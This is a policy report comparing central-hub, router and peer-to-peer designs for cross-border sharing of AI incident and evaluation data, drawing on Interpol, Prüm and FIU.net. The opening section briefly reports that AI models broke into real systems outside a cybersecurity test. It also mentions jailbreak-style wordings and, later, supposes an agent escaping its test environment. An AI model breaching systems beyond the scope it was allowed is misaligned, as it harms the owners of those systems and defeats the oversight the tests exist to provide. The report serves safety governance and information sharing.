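# Hub and peer-to-peer designs for sharing AI incident and evaluation data between countries

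## What is shared, and the ways to connect the parties

In AI incident and evaluation sharing, AI developers and governments exchange reports of AI system failures and results from tests on AI models. Similar exchanges have existed in aviation, policing and cybersecurity for decades, but those for AI are recent and mostly voluntary. The parties can send all data through one central body (a hub), send it directly to one another (peer-to-peer), or combine the two (a hybrid).

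Suppose a developer discovers that a certain wording gets its model to help with a cyberattack it should refuse. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that an attack on one AI system will likely succeed on another, and that a responsible finder might want to tell a dozen organisations. The governments of countries where people use the affected models would also want to know. But each additional recipient increases the risk that the attack leaks before anyone has fixed the flaw, and the developer would be giving its competitors, and perhaps its regulators, proof of a fault in its own product.

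The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* covers a weakness shared by four competing companies' coding agents (programs that write and run code for a user). *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. A survey of reporting forms and policies can miss private arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes one such arrangement, a March 2025 agreement among members of the Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most capable models.

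A 2026 case shows how incidents with a common cause can look unrelated when nobody compares them. In May, during cybersecurity tests by a company called Irregular, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems outside the test. OpenAI attributed its part to a misunderstanding with Irregular: the test systems had live internet access, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July and that the four companies disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks, with Google last. For months the press had covered them as separate breakouts, which would be evidence of a problem with the models rather than with one supplier's badly configured test environment. Irregular could connect the four cases only because all four companies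 happened to buy tests from it.

Some governments get more information than others. According to Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them to the US government, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. A country without a leading developer has no such channel. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses across borders, to supplement safety information that now comes largely from the developers. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* says expert talks will follow but gives no timetable.

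### The kinds of data

The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks better information sharing second among its priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It lists incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities, emerging threats and lessons about defence as things to share. AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, also hold evaluation data (test results and the questions and methods behind them). A leak would hurt different people depending on the kind of information, so a single set of handling rules is hard to defend.

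An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke a limit set for it. Laws define the term more narrowly. A leaked report can damage the reporting company's reputation, lead to legal action against it, and expose the people the report describes. The US standards agency NIST, in its 2016 guide to sharing cyber threat information, adds that disclosure can disrupt an investigation or spoil material for later legal proceedings. A leak is more dangerous when the incident is a break-in at an AI company. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, advises the British and American AI institutes to keep detailed reports of such break-ins out of their international network, because the details could help a thief reach the model. A less detailed version might still be suitable to share.

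A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, roughly like a failed intrusion in cybersecurity. The 2014 draft of NIST's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* notes that companies often treat reports of failed intrusions as less sensitive, since partners cannot readily infer a company's weaknesses from them. Such reports also need less redaction, so companies can share them faster. The comparison is imperfect for AI. A failed intrusion has often failed because a defence held, but when an AI agent leaves its test environment and happens to damage nothing, the report reveals which barrier failed. The company that reports it bears most of the risk, and there is no visible harm to force it to report.

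Longpre and colleagues define a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They define "hazard" the same way, and say that security specialists use the first term and safety engineers the second. "Flaw" is their broadest term and covers any condition that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. A leaked vulnerability endangers the users of every product that contains it until each developer fixes it, even though those users had no part in the exchange.

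Threat information describes attackers: the internet addresses they use, the files they leave behind, and how they work. Leaking this information hurts the defenders. Attackers who learn what a company can detect will change their methods, which NIST calls threat shifting, and an operation to take down their network may fail.

Whether to share evaluation results depends largely on whether the model has been released. Before release, competitors can learn from the results what is coming, and an institute that leaks them may lose the developer's trust, which matters a good deal where no law compels the company to cooperate. Thurnherr also worries about rival states, and about malicious users who could learn from a result which line of work is promising. After release, the same results fall into what Thurnherr calls a grey area, where sharing is decided case by case.

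Evaluation methods include techniques for drawing dangerous capabilities out of a model. If these techniques leak, the public bears the risk, since a technique that gets a model to display its knowledge of weapons in a test will work for an attacker too. A leak can also spoil the test, because a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to answer them. General testing standards and software such as Inspect, the British institute's testing platform, carry little of this danger, and Thurnherr would share both by default. The whole classification is based on judgement, not on a record of actual leaks, and Thurnherr expects it to change if institutes gain the power to demand information from companies.

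### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum uses timing, direction and purpose to distinguish three activities that people often conflate: information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is continuous, runs in every direction among companies, researchers and governments, and serves learning and prevention. Incident reporting follows a particular event that meets defined criteria. A company formally notifies an authority within a set period, usually because a law requires it, so that the authority can exercise oversight. Incident response takes place in real time, once someone has identified an incident, to contain the damage and restore the system. The company's own teams lead the response, with outside help where needed.

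In the example of the flaw, warning rival developers is sharing. If someone has already used the flaw to cause serious harm, notifying a regulator is reporting, and blocking the requests that exploit it is response.

The design of a channel depends on whether it is for reporting, sharing or response. Reports go to a central authority named in law, and the information can stop there. Other companies and countries learn from a one-way report only if the authority passes the lesson on. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that the EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Sharing has no natural centre, so its designers have to decide whether to have one. Response mainly requires a contact who answers at once.

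The Forum and GovAI disagree about how near misses should be reported. The Forum considers voluntary channels better suited to them, and it warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange can trigger a duty to report. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, along with a trial of safe harbours (protection from penalties for those who report early and candidly). It argues that the public learned of recent incidents only through researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies that AI agents had breached. The Forum's preference is unsurprising, since its members would bear the new duty. Its warning is sound, but it is more a reason to keep the voluntary and mandatory channels separate than a reason to reject mandatory reporting. Its other objection, that a broad definition can produce so many trivial reports that serious ones are missed,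 is a stronger argument against GovAI's proposal.

### Four designs

In the 2014 NIST draft, Johnson, Badger and Waltermire divided sharing architectures into centralized, peer-to-peer and hybrid types. For AI data, it helps to split the centralized type in two, because a centre that keeps records has different weaknesses from one that only forwards them.

A storing hub collects records from every party, keeps them and passes them on. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, long a coordinator for software vulnerabilities, does much the same for AI flaws. Its experts review each incoming report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and vendors. In *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute explains that a coordinator can check whether other vendors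 have the same weakness, which someone who spots a problem in one model is not doing. But Longpre and colleagues warn that a central stock of unrepaired flaws attracts attackers.

A routing hub, or router, passes all messages between the parties without keeping records of them. One party asks whether anybody has seen a certain failure, the router forwards the question to the others, and their answers come back through it. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool that applies this idea to finished reports. A user fills in one form and picks the recipients, and the software sends them the report, by default without storing it on a server. According to Zhu and colleagues, it could deliver to only a few organisations in July 2026. Some of the intended recipients are incident databases, so the reports they receive are still stored there.

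In peer-to-peer exchange, no central body handles the data. Two institutes that trust each other can swap results that neither would share with a larger group, and Thurnherr allows for this with the most sensitive material. The weakness is that no one sees all the data. Four companies that share a faulty supplier would discover the common cause of their incidents only if two of them happened to compare cases.

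A hybrid leaves the records with their owners and centralises something smaller, such as an index, a router for some of the traffic, or a set of common rules. One method is hit/no-hit matching, in which a developer submits a coded description of its flaw and learns only whether another party holds a matching record. It must then ask that party for the details, and the party may refuse. A hybrid closely resembles a routing hub, except that at least some of the traffic can go directly between the parties.

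Papers on this subject use the same terms differently. Engineers tend to call a system "federated" when its members keep their own data. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses the word for nearly the opposite, a centralized framework that a single government authority prescribes and other bodies then adapt. The same paper uses "hybrid" for a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, while *AI Security Priorities* uses it for arrangements between public and private bodies, and neither meaning specifies who connects to whom.

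The term "hub" is confusing because it does not distinguish between who stores the data, who decides on access and who sets the rules. In FLARE-AI, the centre stores nothing by default and the reporter decides who receives the report, but the project team chose the categories that every report must fit. Longpre and colleagues concede that defining a reportable flaw involves value judgements which others may dispute. A hub can also store all the data without deciding who has access, if it respects originator control, the rule that whoever supplied the data decides who may see it and for what use. A government that refuses to join a "hub" may object only to foreign storage, which requires a different remedy from an objection to foreign rules.

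As membership grows, a hub requires far fewer agreements than a complete peer-to-peer network. For *n* parties, the network needs a bilateral agreement for each pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total, while a hub needs only *n*, one for each member.

| Parties | Bilateral agreements | Agreements with a hub | Bilateral agreements the last party to join must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 66 | 12 | 11 |
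| 27 | 351 | 27 | 26 |

The Forum's pilot has six companies, and the EU has 27 member states. With three parties, both designs need the same number of links, and with two, a hub needs more. The formula somewhat overstates the hub's advantage, because many pairs have nothing to exchange and a group of 27 can sign one common agreement instead of 351 separate ones. Each pair that does exchange data still needs a secure connection and people who know each other. A hub's terms are also harder to agree on, because they have to satisfy every member, including the most cautious, while a bilateral agreement has to satisfy only two.

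### Three tests

Three tests help assess whether an exchange is safe to use, which can't be judged from the number of agreements. The tests apply to both AI exchanges and the older ones.

Confidentiality means that a record reaches only the people its supplier has approved. These include the hub's operator, and each additional holder raises the chance of a leak. De-identification removes whatever would reveal who reported an event or whom it concerns. This gives some protection, but the 2014 NIST draft notes that recipients cannot ask an anonymous source what a report means. De-identification may give frontier developers little protection, because in a group of six companies a description of the model can be enough to identify its maker.

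A centre can fail because of a technical fault or an attack, or because a government stops paying for it or a law lapses. If its loss stops the whole system, it is a single point of failure. Copies of the data held elsewhere, direct contacts between members and an agreed fallback can help the parties keep sharing without it. NIST advises organisations to set up sharing agreements before an incident, and the same advice applies to fallback arrangements, which are difficult to negotiate during an outage.

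An exchange is captured when one member, funder, operator or industry controls it for its own ends. This can happen without an obvious takeover, as when an operator withholds an awkward report or a funder narrows what the exchange covers. Longpre and colleagues argue that central coordinating bodies need governance that parties with competing interests can trust, and they admit that machine-readable formats like their own may favour large organisations with the staff to adopt them. Peer-to-peer exchange has a similar problem, because the party with the most valuable data can choose whom to favour and outsiders may never find out.

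The tests can conflict. If every member keeps a full copy of the records, the exchange can continue without its hub, but a thief could steal the records from any member. That risk outweighs the benefit for a collection of unrepaired flaws, but it is negligible for a shared list of incident definitions, which nobody could misuse.

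## Interpol: a central body whose members own the data

Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, connects the police forces of 196 countries. It is a storing hub because its headquarters keeps the shared databases, but each country decides who may see the records it supplies. This originator control lets governments that distrust one another use the same system. It does much less to protect people outside the exchange, and governments have used Interpol's alerts to pursue opponents who fled abroad.

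### The Secretariat, the bureaus and the network

Every member country designates a National Central Bureau, the office that handles its dealings with Interpol. The General Secretariat, based in Lyon, runs the shared system. The members meet once a year in a General Assembly to vote on the rules, and they elect an Executive Committee to supervise the Secretariat between meetings.

INTERPOL's (2024) *Rules on the Processing of Data* divides the work between the bureaus and the Secretariat. Suppose police in one country want border guards elsewhere to look out for a stolen passport. Their bureau checks that the data are accurate and lawful, chooses a level of confidentiality, and uses I-24/7, Interpol's secure communication network, to enter the record in a database that the Secretariat hosts. Border guards in another country can search the database themselves if their own bureau has authorised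 them. If they find a match, their bureau should ask the first one whether the record is still correct before anybody detains the traveller, although national law may allow an arrest during that check.

The bureau that supplied the record is responsible for its accuracy, Interpol is responsible for its own misuse of the record, and the country that finds the traveller is responsible for what its officers do next. At least six months before a record expires, the Secretariat asks the owner whether to keep it, and the system deletes it unless the owner asks for an extension.

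The databases and the network both depend on the Secretariat, which makes it a technical single point of failure. Under the rules, if a bureau loses direct access to a database, Secretariat staff can search it on the bureau's behalf. Bureaus can also keep downloaded copies for up to six months, provided they update them weekly. If the whole system is about to stop working, the Secretary General, who heads the Secretariat, can take emergency measures after consulting Interpol's president. The best protection, which doesn't come from the rules, is that countries keep their own wanted lists and can contact each other bilaterally or through regional arrangements. Without Interpol they would still have their own data, but they could no longer ask all the other members at once.

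### Who may see a record

Under Article 7 of the rules, a bureau keeps control over its data "at all times". Article 58 allows it to bar another country from all the data the bureau has recorded, or only from data on a particular person, object or event. Any such restriction is confidential and must apply to all of that country's agencies.

When a search matches a record that the searching bureau is barred from seeing, the Secretariat may forward the query to the record's owner, which can then decide whether to respond. This resembles hit/no-hit matching, except that the searching bureau need not be told that a match exists. Another member may therefore have relevant information even when a search returns nothing.

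The owner keeps its rights over a record after another country has read it. A bureau must check for restrictions before passing the record to a third country. Before using the record for a different purpose, it must tell the owner, which normally has ten days to object. Before a country downloads part of a database, every other bureau has 15 days to exclude its own data. The Secretariat needs the owner's permission to publish anything.

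The owner keeps its veto even in an emergency. If restricted data could avert a real and imminent threat to people or property, the Secretariat tells the owner and sets a deadline that fits the danger. The restriction lapses if the owner does not reply in time, but stands if the owner expressly objects. This is a sensible way to deal with a slow or absent official, but it cannot override a government that is determined to keep its data secret.

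These controls are mostly legal rather than technical, so a foreign officer who has read a record can still pass it on against the rules, and the owner may never find out.

### Notices, diffusions and messages

A notice is a request or warning that the Secretariat publishes to all members. The best known is the red notice, which asks police everywhere to find a person and hold them for extradition. Each country decides what legal effect to give a red notice, which is not an international arrest warrant. To obtain one, a bureau must normally show that the offence is a serious ordinary crime, punishable by at least two years in prison if the person has yet to stand trial. It must also supply a summary of the facts, the charges and a reference to a valid arrest warrant. The bureau need only send a copy of the warrant "whenever possible", so the reviewers may have little beyond the requesting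 government's account.

A bureau that requests a notice gives up its right to bar other countries' police from the data in it. It can instead send a diffusion, a similar request that goes directly to the countries it selects, while Interpol keeps a copy in its database. The Secretariat may suggest a diffusion when a request is not meant for every member, or when the data are sufficient for a diffusion but not for a notice.

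Bureaus can also message one another over I-24/7 without creating a central record, and this is by far the largest channel. *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (Charlie Magri and Ted Bromund, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares the three routes and gives the volumes shown in the last column below.

| Route | Recipients | Central record | Interpol's review | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
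| Notice | All members | Yes | Before publication | 27,525 |
| Diffusion | Bureaus the sender chooses | Yes | Usually, but recipients may already have it | 30,015 |
| Message | Bureaus the sender chooses | Only if the sender consents or copies in the Secretariat | Only if the Secretariat is a recipient, has permission or learns of a possible breach | Tens of millions a year |

None of the three is strictly a peer-to-peer exchange, because all of them run over Interpol's network, with Interpol acting as a routing hub for messages. A diffusion is direct only in that the sender picks the recipients and the Secretariat does not act as an intermediary.

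The timing of the review matters most for alerts that can lead to an arrest. INTERPOL's *Compliance and review* explains that other countries cannot see a red notice until the reviewers approve it. A diffusion for a wanted person reaches the chosen bureaus by email at once, with a warning that the legal review is not finished. If the reviewers then reject it, the Secretariat has to ask every recipient to correct its national files. The direct route is faster, but it relies on the officer who reads the email to be cautious.

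Messages get even less scrutiny. In November 2024 the General Assembly amended Article 22 of the data rules so that the Secretariat may not read a message sent between bureaus unless it is a recipient, has permission, or becomes aware of a potential violation. A year later the Assembly similarly limited the access of Interpol's independent oversight body. Magri and Bromund point out that a government whose red notice Interpol has refused as political could send the same request by message the next day. Interpol forbids this, because a refusal on political or human rights grounds bars any further use of its channels in the case. But to detect such a breach it now relies largely on somebody reporting it, and the target will ordinarily never learn of the message.

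Magri represents people who challenge Interpol alerts, so he has an interest in wider oversight, but the text of Article 22 supports his reading. One argument for the restriction is that police forces that expect a central office to read their correspondence may move it to channels with no common rules. Interpol has in effect put confidentiality between its members ahead of protection for the people they write about.

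### Alerts against opponents abroad

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids the organisation to undertake any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL* (Magri, Bromund and Grossman, 2026) describes this neutrality as what lets states with opposed political systems use the same channel. Some of those states have used it to pursue critics abroad, typically by presenting them as ordinary criminals.

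An Interpol alert can do serious damage even when Interpol withdraws it quickly. Idris Hasan, a Uyghur from western China, left the country in 2012 and settled in Turkey. After police in Istanbul began to question him, he set out for Amsterdam by way of Morocco, hoping to get asylum. Officers at Casablanca airport detained him in July 2021 on a red notice that China had requested. *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026) reports that Interpol cancelled the notice in August 2021, apparently after receiving new information. Hasan still spent 43 months in a Moroccan jail, until 2025.

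The review before publication was the first check to fail. Interpol's reviewers are supposed to ask whether the person is a refugee or political activist and whether the request has a political background. Hasan was still on his way to seek asylum, so there may have been no refugee decision for them to find. But China's treatment of Uyghurs was widely known by 2021, so Beijing's request for a Uyghur living abroad was an obvious one to examine more closely.

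The second review worked, but it came after the arrest and had no power over Morocco. When Interpol deletes a red notice, it informs all members within a day. It cannot order anyone's release, and its decision does not affect the criminal case in the requesting country or stop the two governments from cooperating by other means. Ben Keith and Rhys Davies, lawyers who specialise in Interpol cases, proposed in November 2026 that countries require a clear basis in their own law for any detention that an Interpol alert triggers. Such a rule would at least force the arresting country to justify the detention once the alert was deleted.

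It is hard to establish how common such cases are. Peters & Peters' *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026) reports 11 documented incidents in 2025, including requests linked to Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan. This is a minimum, because diffusions are not public and many people learn of an alert only when police detain them. Lawyers told Tatlow that they believe China and Russia are among the worst offenders, and that Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey also issue politically motivated notices. China says it follows Interpol's rules. Interpol could help settle the matter by publishing how many red notices each country requests, but it says its data rules prevent this.

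### Refusals, appeals and sanctions

In 2016 Interpol set up its Notices and Diffusions Task Force, a team of lawyers, police officers and other specialists, to review incoming requests. The team checks them using software, information about political conditions in the countries concerned, and Interpol's own files. If it has doubts, it can ask the requesting bureau for more evidence or ask another country why it refused to extradite the person sought. Since 2018 it has also reviewed older red notices and wanted-person diffusions.

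Interpol's figures on abusive alerts count only the abuses it caught. In Euronews (2023), Interpol argues that the problem is small because in 2021 it refused or cancelled 483 of 23,716 alerts for wanted persons, about 2%, on human rights or neutrality grounds. Hasan's notice would have entered these figures as a success once Interpol cancelled it, and an abusive notice that nobody challenged would not appear in them.

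The totals have since risen. Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued* reports a record 15,548 red notices in 2024. That year the task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions, 54% more than the 1,598 in 2023. NGM's *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* attributes 111 of these decisions to Article 2 of the constitution, which concerns human rights, 194 to Article 3, and 2,157 to other reasons. Interpol can also turn down a request because the offence is too minor or the data are incomplete, so the total is a poor measure of political abuse. Articles 2 and 3 together account for 305 decisions, about one in eight, down from 483 in 2021. If the two counts cover the same kinds of alert, the fall might mean that there is less abuse or that it is better disguised.

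A person who finds out about an alert can apply to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, the independent oversight body whose access to messages the Assembly limited. The Commission can tell applicants what data Interpol holds on them, and Interpol must follow its orders to correct or delete that data. Red Notice Law Journal's *Lyon, France* (2026) reports that the Commission received 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, up from 975 in 2017. The Commission has nine months to decide on a deletion, which is a long time for someone in custody. The lawyer Sandra Grossman told Tatlow that slowness was a major problem, and that it arose because the parts of Interpol that check for abuse were given too little money or priority.

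*Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), by the European defence lawyers' association ECBA, proposes changes to deal with delays, disclosure to applicants, diffusions and the Commission's independence. In July 2026 Interpol was still asking civil society to contribute to a review of the Commission's statute.

If a bureau keeps sending improper requests, Interpol's Secretariat can also examine everything it sends more closely, or suspend some or all of its rights to use the system. Interpol usually keeps these measures secret. It imposed them on Russia in recent years, and Magri told Tatlow that it may since have lifted at least some, but even specialist lawyers are not sure. An Interpol spokesperson said that confidentiality encourages the country concerned to cooperate, avoids politicisation and protects police work in other areas. This may be true of relations between police forces, but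 secrecy harms the defendant, who cannot show a court abroad that Interpol itself has stopped trusting the government behind the alert.

### Money and office

A government can also seek influence over Interpol through its offices and its budget. In November 2021 the General Assembly elected Ahmed Naser al-Raisi, a general in the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates, as president for a four-year term. Former detainees had accused him of responsibility for torture, which the Emirates denied. The Emirates had earlier pledged 50 million euros to Interpol projects through a foundation in Geneva, a large sum for Interpol. Critics saw a risk that a government accused of misusing red notices was buying goodwill in the organisation that reviews them. Interpol replied that the presidency is a part-time, unpaid post and that the Secretary General runs the organisation from day to day.

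The reply is accurate about individual alerts, since the Secretariat's staff decide on those. It is less reassuring about sanctions, because the president chairs the Executive Committee, and the Secretariat needs that committee's approval to suspend a bureau's rights for a long period. The committee also approves new databases and sets the maximum time for keeping each type of data. The president has only one of several votes on the committee, and a donation does not by itself prove that anyone changed a decision. But Interpol keeps sanctions confidential, so outsiders could not easily tell if someone had.

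The Assembly's meeting in Hong Kong in late 2026 raised a similar question about China. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"*, report that the city's leader, John Lee, used the opening to promote police work based on "proactive disruption" through Interpol. They regard this as a threat to dissidents who have left China. Interpol also signed an agreement at the meeting that makes Hong Kong's police academy a training partner, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). Hosting a conference and training officers can affect what police from other countries regard as normal practice, although neither gives a country control over notices. Reviews of individual alerts would not detect this influence.

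How much Interpol spends on reviewing alerts may matter as much as who pays. If Grossman is right that review is short of money, members can weaken the safeguards without attacking them, by funding new alerts more generously than the staff who check them.

### Using the model for AI reports

Interpol shows that originator control can work among nearly 200 governments, including some hostile to each other. An AI exchange could adopt several of its rules with little change. A party could hide a flaw from one country and share it with the rest, object before anyone reused its report for another purpose, and set a date on which its record would expire unless renewed. The emergency procedure would suit a dangerous flaw in a widely used model, because the developer would have a short time to object but could not block a warning by not answering.

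The rules would need one substantial change for AI data, because most of it starts with private developers. At Interpol, the right to restrict access belongs mainly to the national bureau, and a company or local police force that supplies data through the bureau depends on its decisions. If an AI institute took the bureau's role, the developer's home government would decide which other governments saw the developer's report. A developer might accept that from its own government, but it would have less assurance than if it controlled access itself. Foreign governments would also have to trust that the institute was not withholding information to protect a national champion.

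Interpol also has alerts about methods and threats, which are closer to AI reports than red notices are. A purple notice describes how offenders work, including the devices they use and how they conceal them. An orange notice warns of a person, event, object or method that poses an imminent danger to people or property. A national law enforcement authority must assess the threat before Interpol can issue an orange notice about a method. An AI exchange could likewise require an institute to confirm a flaw before a warning goes to every member. It could also let developers alert selected partners earlier, with the report clearly labelled as unchecked.

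That check should be easier for AI than for crime, because a tester with access to a model can often repeat the prompt that made it misbehave, while an Interpol reviewer cannot rerun an alleged fraud. This is true of flaws and many evaluation results, but less so of incidents involving an AI agent in a company's systems, where the reviewer would need logs that the company controls.

The harm from a false report is also different. A false Interpol alert can put someone in jail who has no seat in the exchange and may not know that the alert exists. A false report about an AI model mainly harms a company, which can lose customers or be wrongly ordered to withdraw a product, or it misleads a regulator about where the danger lies. A large developer has lawyers, technical evidence and probably a direct contact at the institute, so it doesn't need the same protection as Hasan did. A nine-month appeal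 would be costly but would not take away anyone's freedom.

Interpol's newest alert, the silver notice, is a better guide to this kind of damage. It helps countries trace criminal assets across borders, and Interpol made it permanent on 1 December (INTERPOL, 2026). Keith told Tatlow that it has fewer checks than a red notice, and that banks may freeze or close accounts long before the owner can get the notice removed, by which time the owner may be bankrupt. A small AI company could suffer similar harm if customers or regulators acted on an unverified report. Some AI incident reports also name or describe individual users whom a developer suspects of crime. Those users face the same risk of wrongful arrest as people named in red notices, so their details need stricter handling than the technical part of the report.

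An AI exchange would also face different incentives. Governments send Interpol too many alerts about their enemies, and most of its safeguards exist to stop bad alerts, whereas AI developers have reason to report too little about themselves. Interpol's checks would help against a developer or government that exaggerated a rival's failures. But reviewing incoming reports cannot reveal missing ones, so the exchange would also need some way to find omissions, such as comparing developers' reports with what outside testers and affected companies have seen.

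## European police and financial intelligence: direct links and a later central router

Interpol's members search databases that its Secretariat keeps for them, but two European exchanges began without a central database. Under the Prüm framework, which began with a treaty signed by seven countries in 2005, police forces search each other's DNA, fingerprint and vehicle records. FIU.net connects financial intelligence units, the national offices to which banks report suspicious transactions. Prüm's direct links became too costly as membership grew, so the EU is building a router to carry the searches while the records stay in national databases. FIU.net kept its design but needed a new operator because Europol, the EU's police agency, had no legal right to run it.

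### A search in two steps

The European Commission's *Implementation of Council Decision 2008/615/JHA* (2012) uses a 2011 killing to show what the Prüm system can do when everything works. In late summer, police in north-western Germany found a man stabbed to death in his flat and a fingerprint on a door frame. There was no evidence of a foreign link, but an automated Prüm search matched the print to a record in Bulgaria, which supplied the details within three hours of the German request. Police in Austria arrested the suspect the next day.

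The search uses hit/no-hit matching. A national contact point first sends a fingerprint or DNA profile, without a name, to another country's database, which automatically reports whether it matches a stored record. After a hit, the requesting country receives a reference number and the matching print or profile so that a forensic expert can check the result. In the second step, an official uses the reference number to request the name and case details. Under the original rules, the country holding the record applied its own law to that request. Vehicle searches skip the second step and return the owner's details at once.

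This method protects the answering country more than the asking country. The answering country withholds names until it has seen a reason to release them, but the asking country must send its evidence to every database it wants to search, including those with no match. This poses little risk for the police, because an unmatched fingerprint is of no use to a foreign force, which must normally delete it after replying. An AI developer would risk more, because a query containing the wording that makes a model misbehave would reveal the attack to companies that had never seen it.

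The reliability of a match also depends on how the records are compared. In 2012 many countries complained that the DNA rules produced matches that experts later found to be false. Laboratories can measure the features of fingerprints and DNA profiles in a standard way, but two testers may describe the same AI flaw in different words. An AI exchange would therefore need common categories before a computer could match anything, and it would probably miss more real matches than Prüm does.

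### The missing connections

In 2008 the Council, where the member states' governments meet, made the main parts of the treaty EU law and gave every country until 26 August 2011 to comply. The design had no central component, so each country had to connect its databases to those of 26 others, separately for each type of data. This is the quadratic growth in links described earlier. For vehicle data, countries could instead make a single connection to Eucaris, an existing network with common software.

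The table combines the European Commission's 2012 count of countries that the Council had cleared to exchange data with the share of links still missing eight years later, from the Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2021).

| Type of data | Countries cleared by October 2012 | Links still missing in December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA profiles | 18 | 28% |
| Fingerprints | 14 | 29% |
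| Vehicle registrations | 13 | 11.6% |

For 27 countries, 28% would be about 100 missing links. Some countries had connected to almost all the others, while some had connected to none.

The Commission blamed the early delays mainly on technical problems and a lack of staff and money. Funding was a serious obstacle in ten of the countries that were not yet ready. Politics also added to the delay. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reported that Ireland needed a new bill after an election brought in a new government. But the Commission pointed out that EU grants and expert help were available, and concluded that the countries mainly lacked political will. It could not take countries that were late to court until December 2014.

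Some governments had a sensible reason to stop early, so lack of will does not fully explain the missing connections. Connecting to a distant country with few shared cases takes roughly as much work as connecting to a neighbour with many. Several governments told the Commission that they had therefore connected only to selected partners. Each choice was defensible, but together they left an incomplete network. An investigator who got "no hit" could not rule out that the record was in a country with no connection. A developer asking about a flaw through a similarly incomplete AI network might wrongly conclude that the flaw was new.

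Eucaris, which handles vehicle data, also has no central component, but its gap was less than half as large as the gaps for DNA and fingerprints. With 27 members, one absent country removes 26 of the 351 pairs, or 7%, so one or two absent countries would produce a gap about the size of Eucaris's. Shared software seems to have solved much of the connection problem without a router. But number plates are also much easier to compare than fingerprints, so the software doesn't explain the whole difference.

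The other main complaint was about the follow-up after a hit, which more connections would not have fixed. Countries used different channels, forms and deadlines for this second step, and investigators sometimes waited weeks or months for a name. The three-hour reply from Bulgaria was not typical. In the 2012 survey, 18 of 24 countries wanted a better follow-up procedure.

### The router

The *Prüm II Regulation* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces the direct connections for DNA and fingerprints with a router, and adds facial images. Each country will need one connection for all three. Vehicle searches will stay on Eucaris, which, according to the regulation, does not need a central component.

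A police officer will submit a print, profile or image to the router, which will send it to all national databases or only those the officer selects. Each database will automatically return any matches. If the requesting country wishes, the router will rank the replies by comparing the returned biometric data with the original. A qualified member of staff must then confirm the match by eye, and the requesting country must send a description of the facts and the offence. After that, the country holding the record has 48 hours to return a set of core data, such as the person's name, date of birth and case number, unless its law requires a judge's permission first.

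The router will keep logs but no fingerprints, profiles or facial images. The logs will record which country or agency made a query, when, which databases received it and which replied. The operator must normally erase them after three years. Each country keeps its own record of which officer made a search and why. The central logs therefore cannot identify a suspect, but they show who is asking whom. In an AI exchange with six members, a similar log could reveal that one developer had searched for a certain type of flaw and that a particular rival had a match, which both might consider confidential.

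eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases, will operate the router. It conducts no investigations, and the regulation bars it from accessing the personal data passing through the router, though there may not be a technical barrier to access. The router presumably has to handle the biometric data in readable form, at least briefly, to rank the replies. If so, an intruder who controlled it could copy the traffic, though there would be no stored database to steal.

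If the router fails, eu-LISA must notify its users automatically and repair it. National contact points must agree on temporary alternatives, but the regulation does not require them to keep the old connections running, and for the countries it binds, it repeals the 2008 rules on direct searches. A broken router will stop every automated search of DNA, fingerprints and faces, whereas a broken link in the old network cut off one pair of countries. Each country will keep its own records and can still send requests by other channels. The Commission's plan includes a backup router, which lowers the risk of an equipment failure but does little against a software fault that both machines share.

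None of this has been tested in practice, as the router is not due to start operating until the second quarter of 2027, according to eu-LISA. Countries will then have a year to begin using it, and the Commission can extend that by up to another year. By the end of that period, at least sixteen years will have passed since the deadline for the direct links. Denmark is not bound by the regulation, so the router will not cover the whole EU.

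### The argument over centralising

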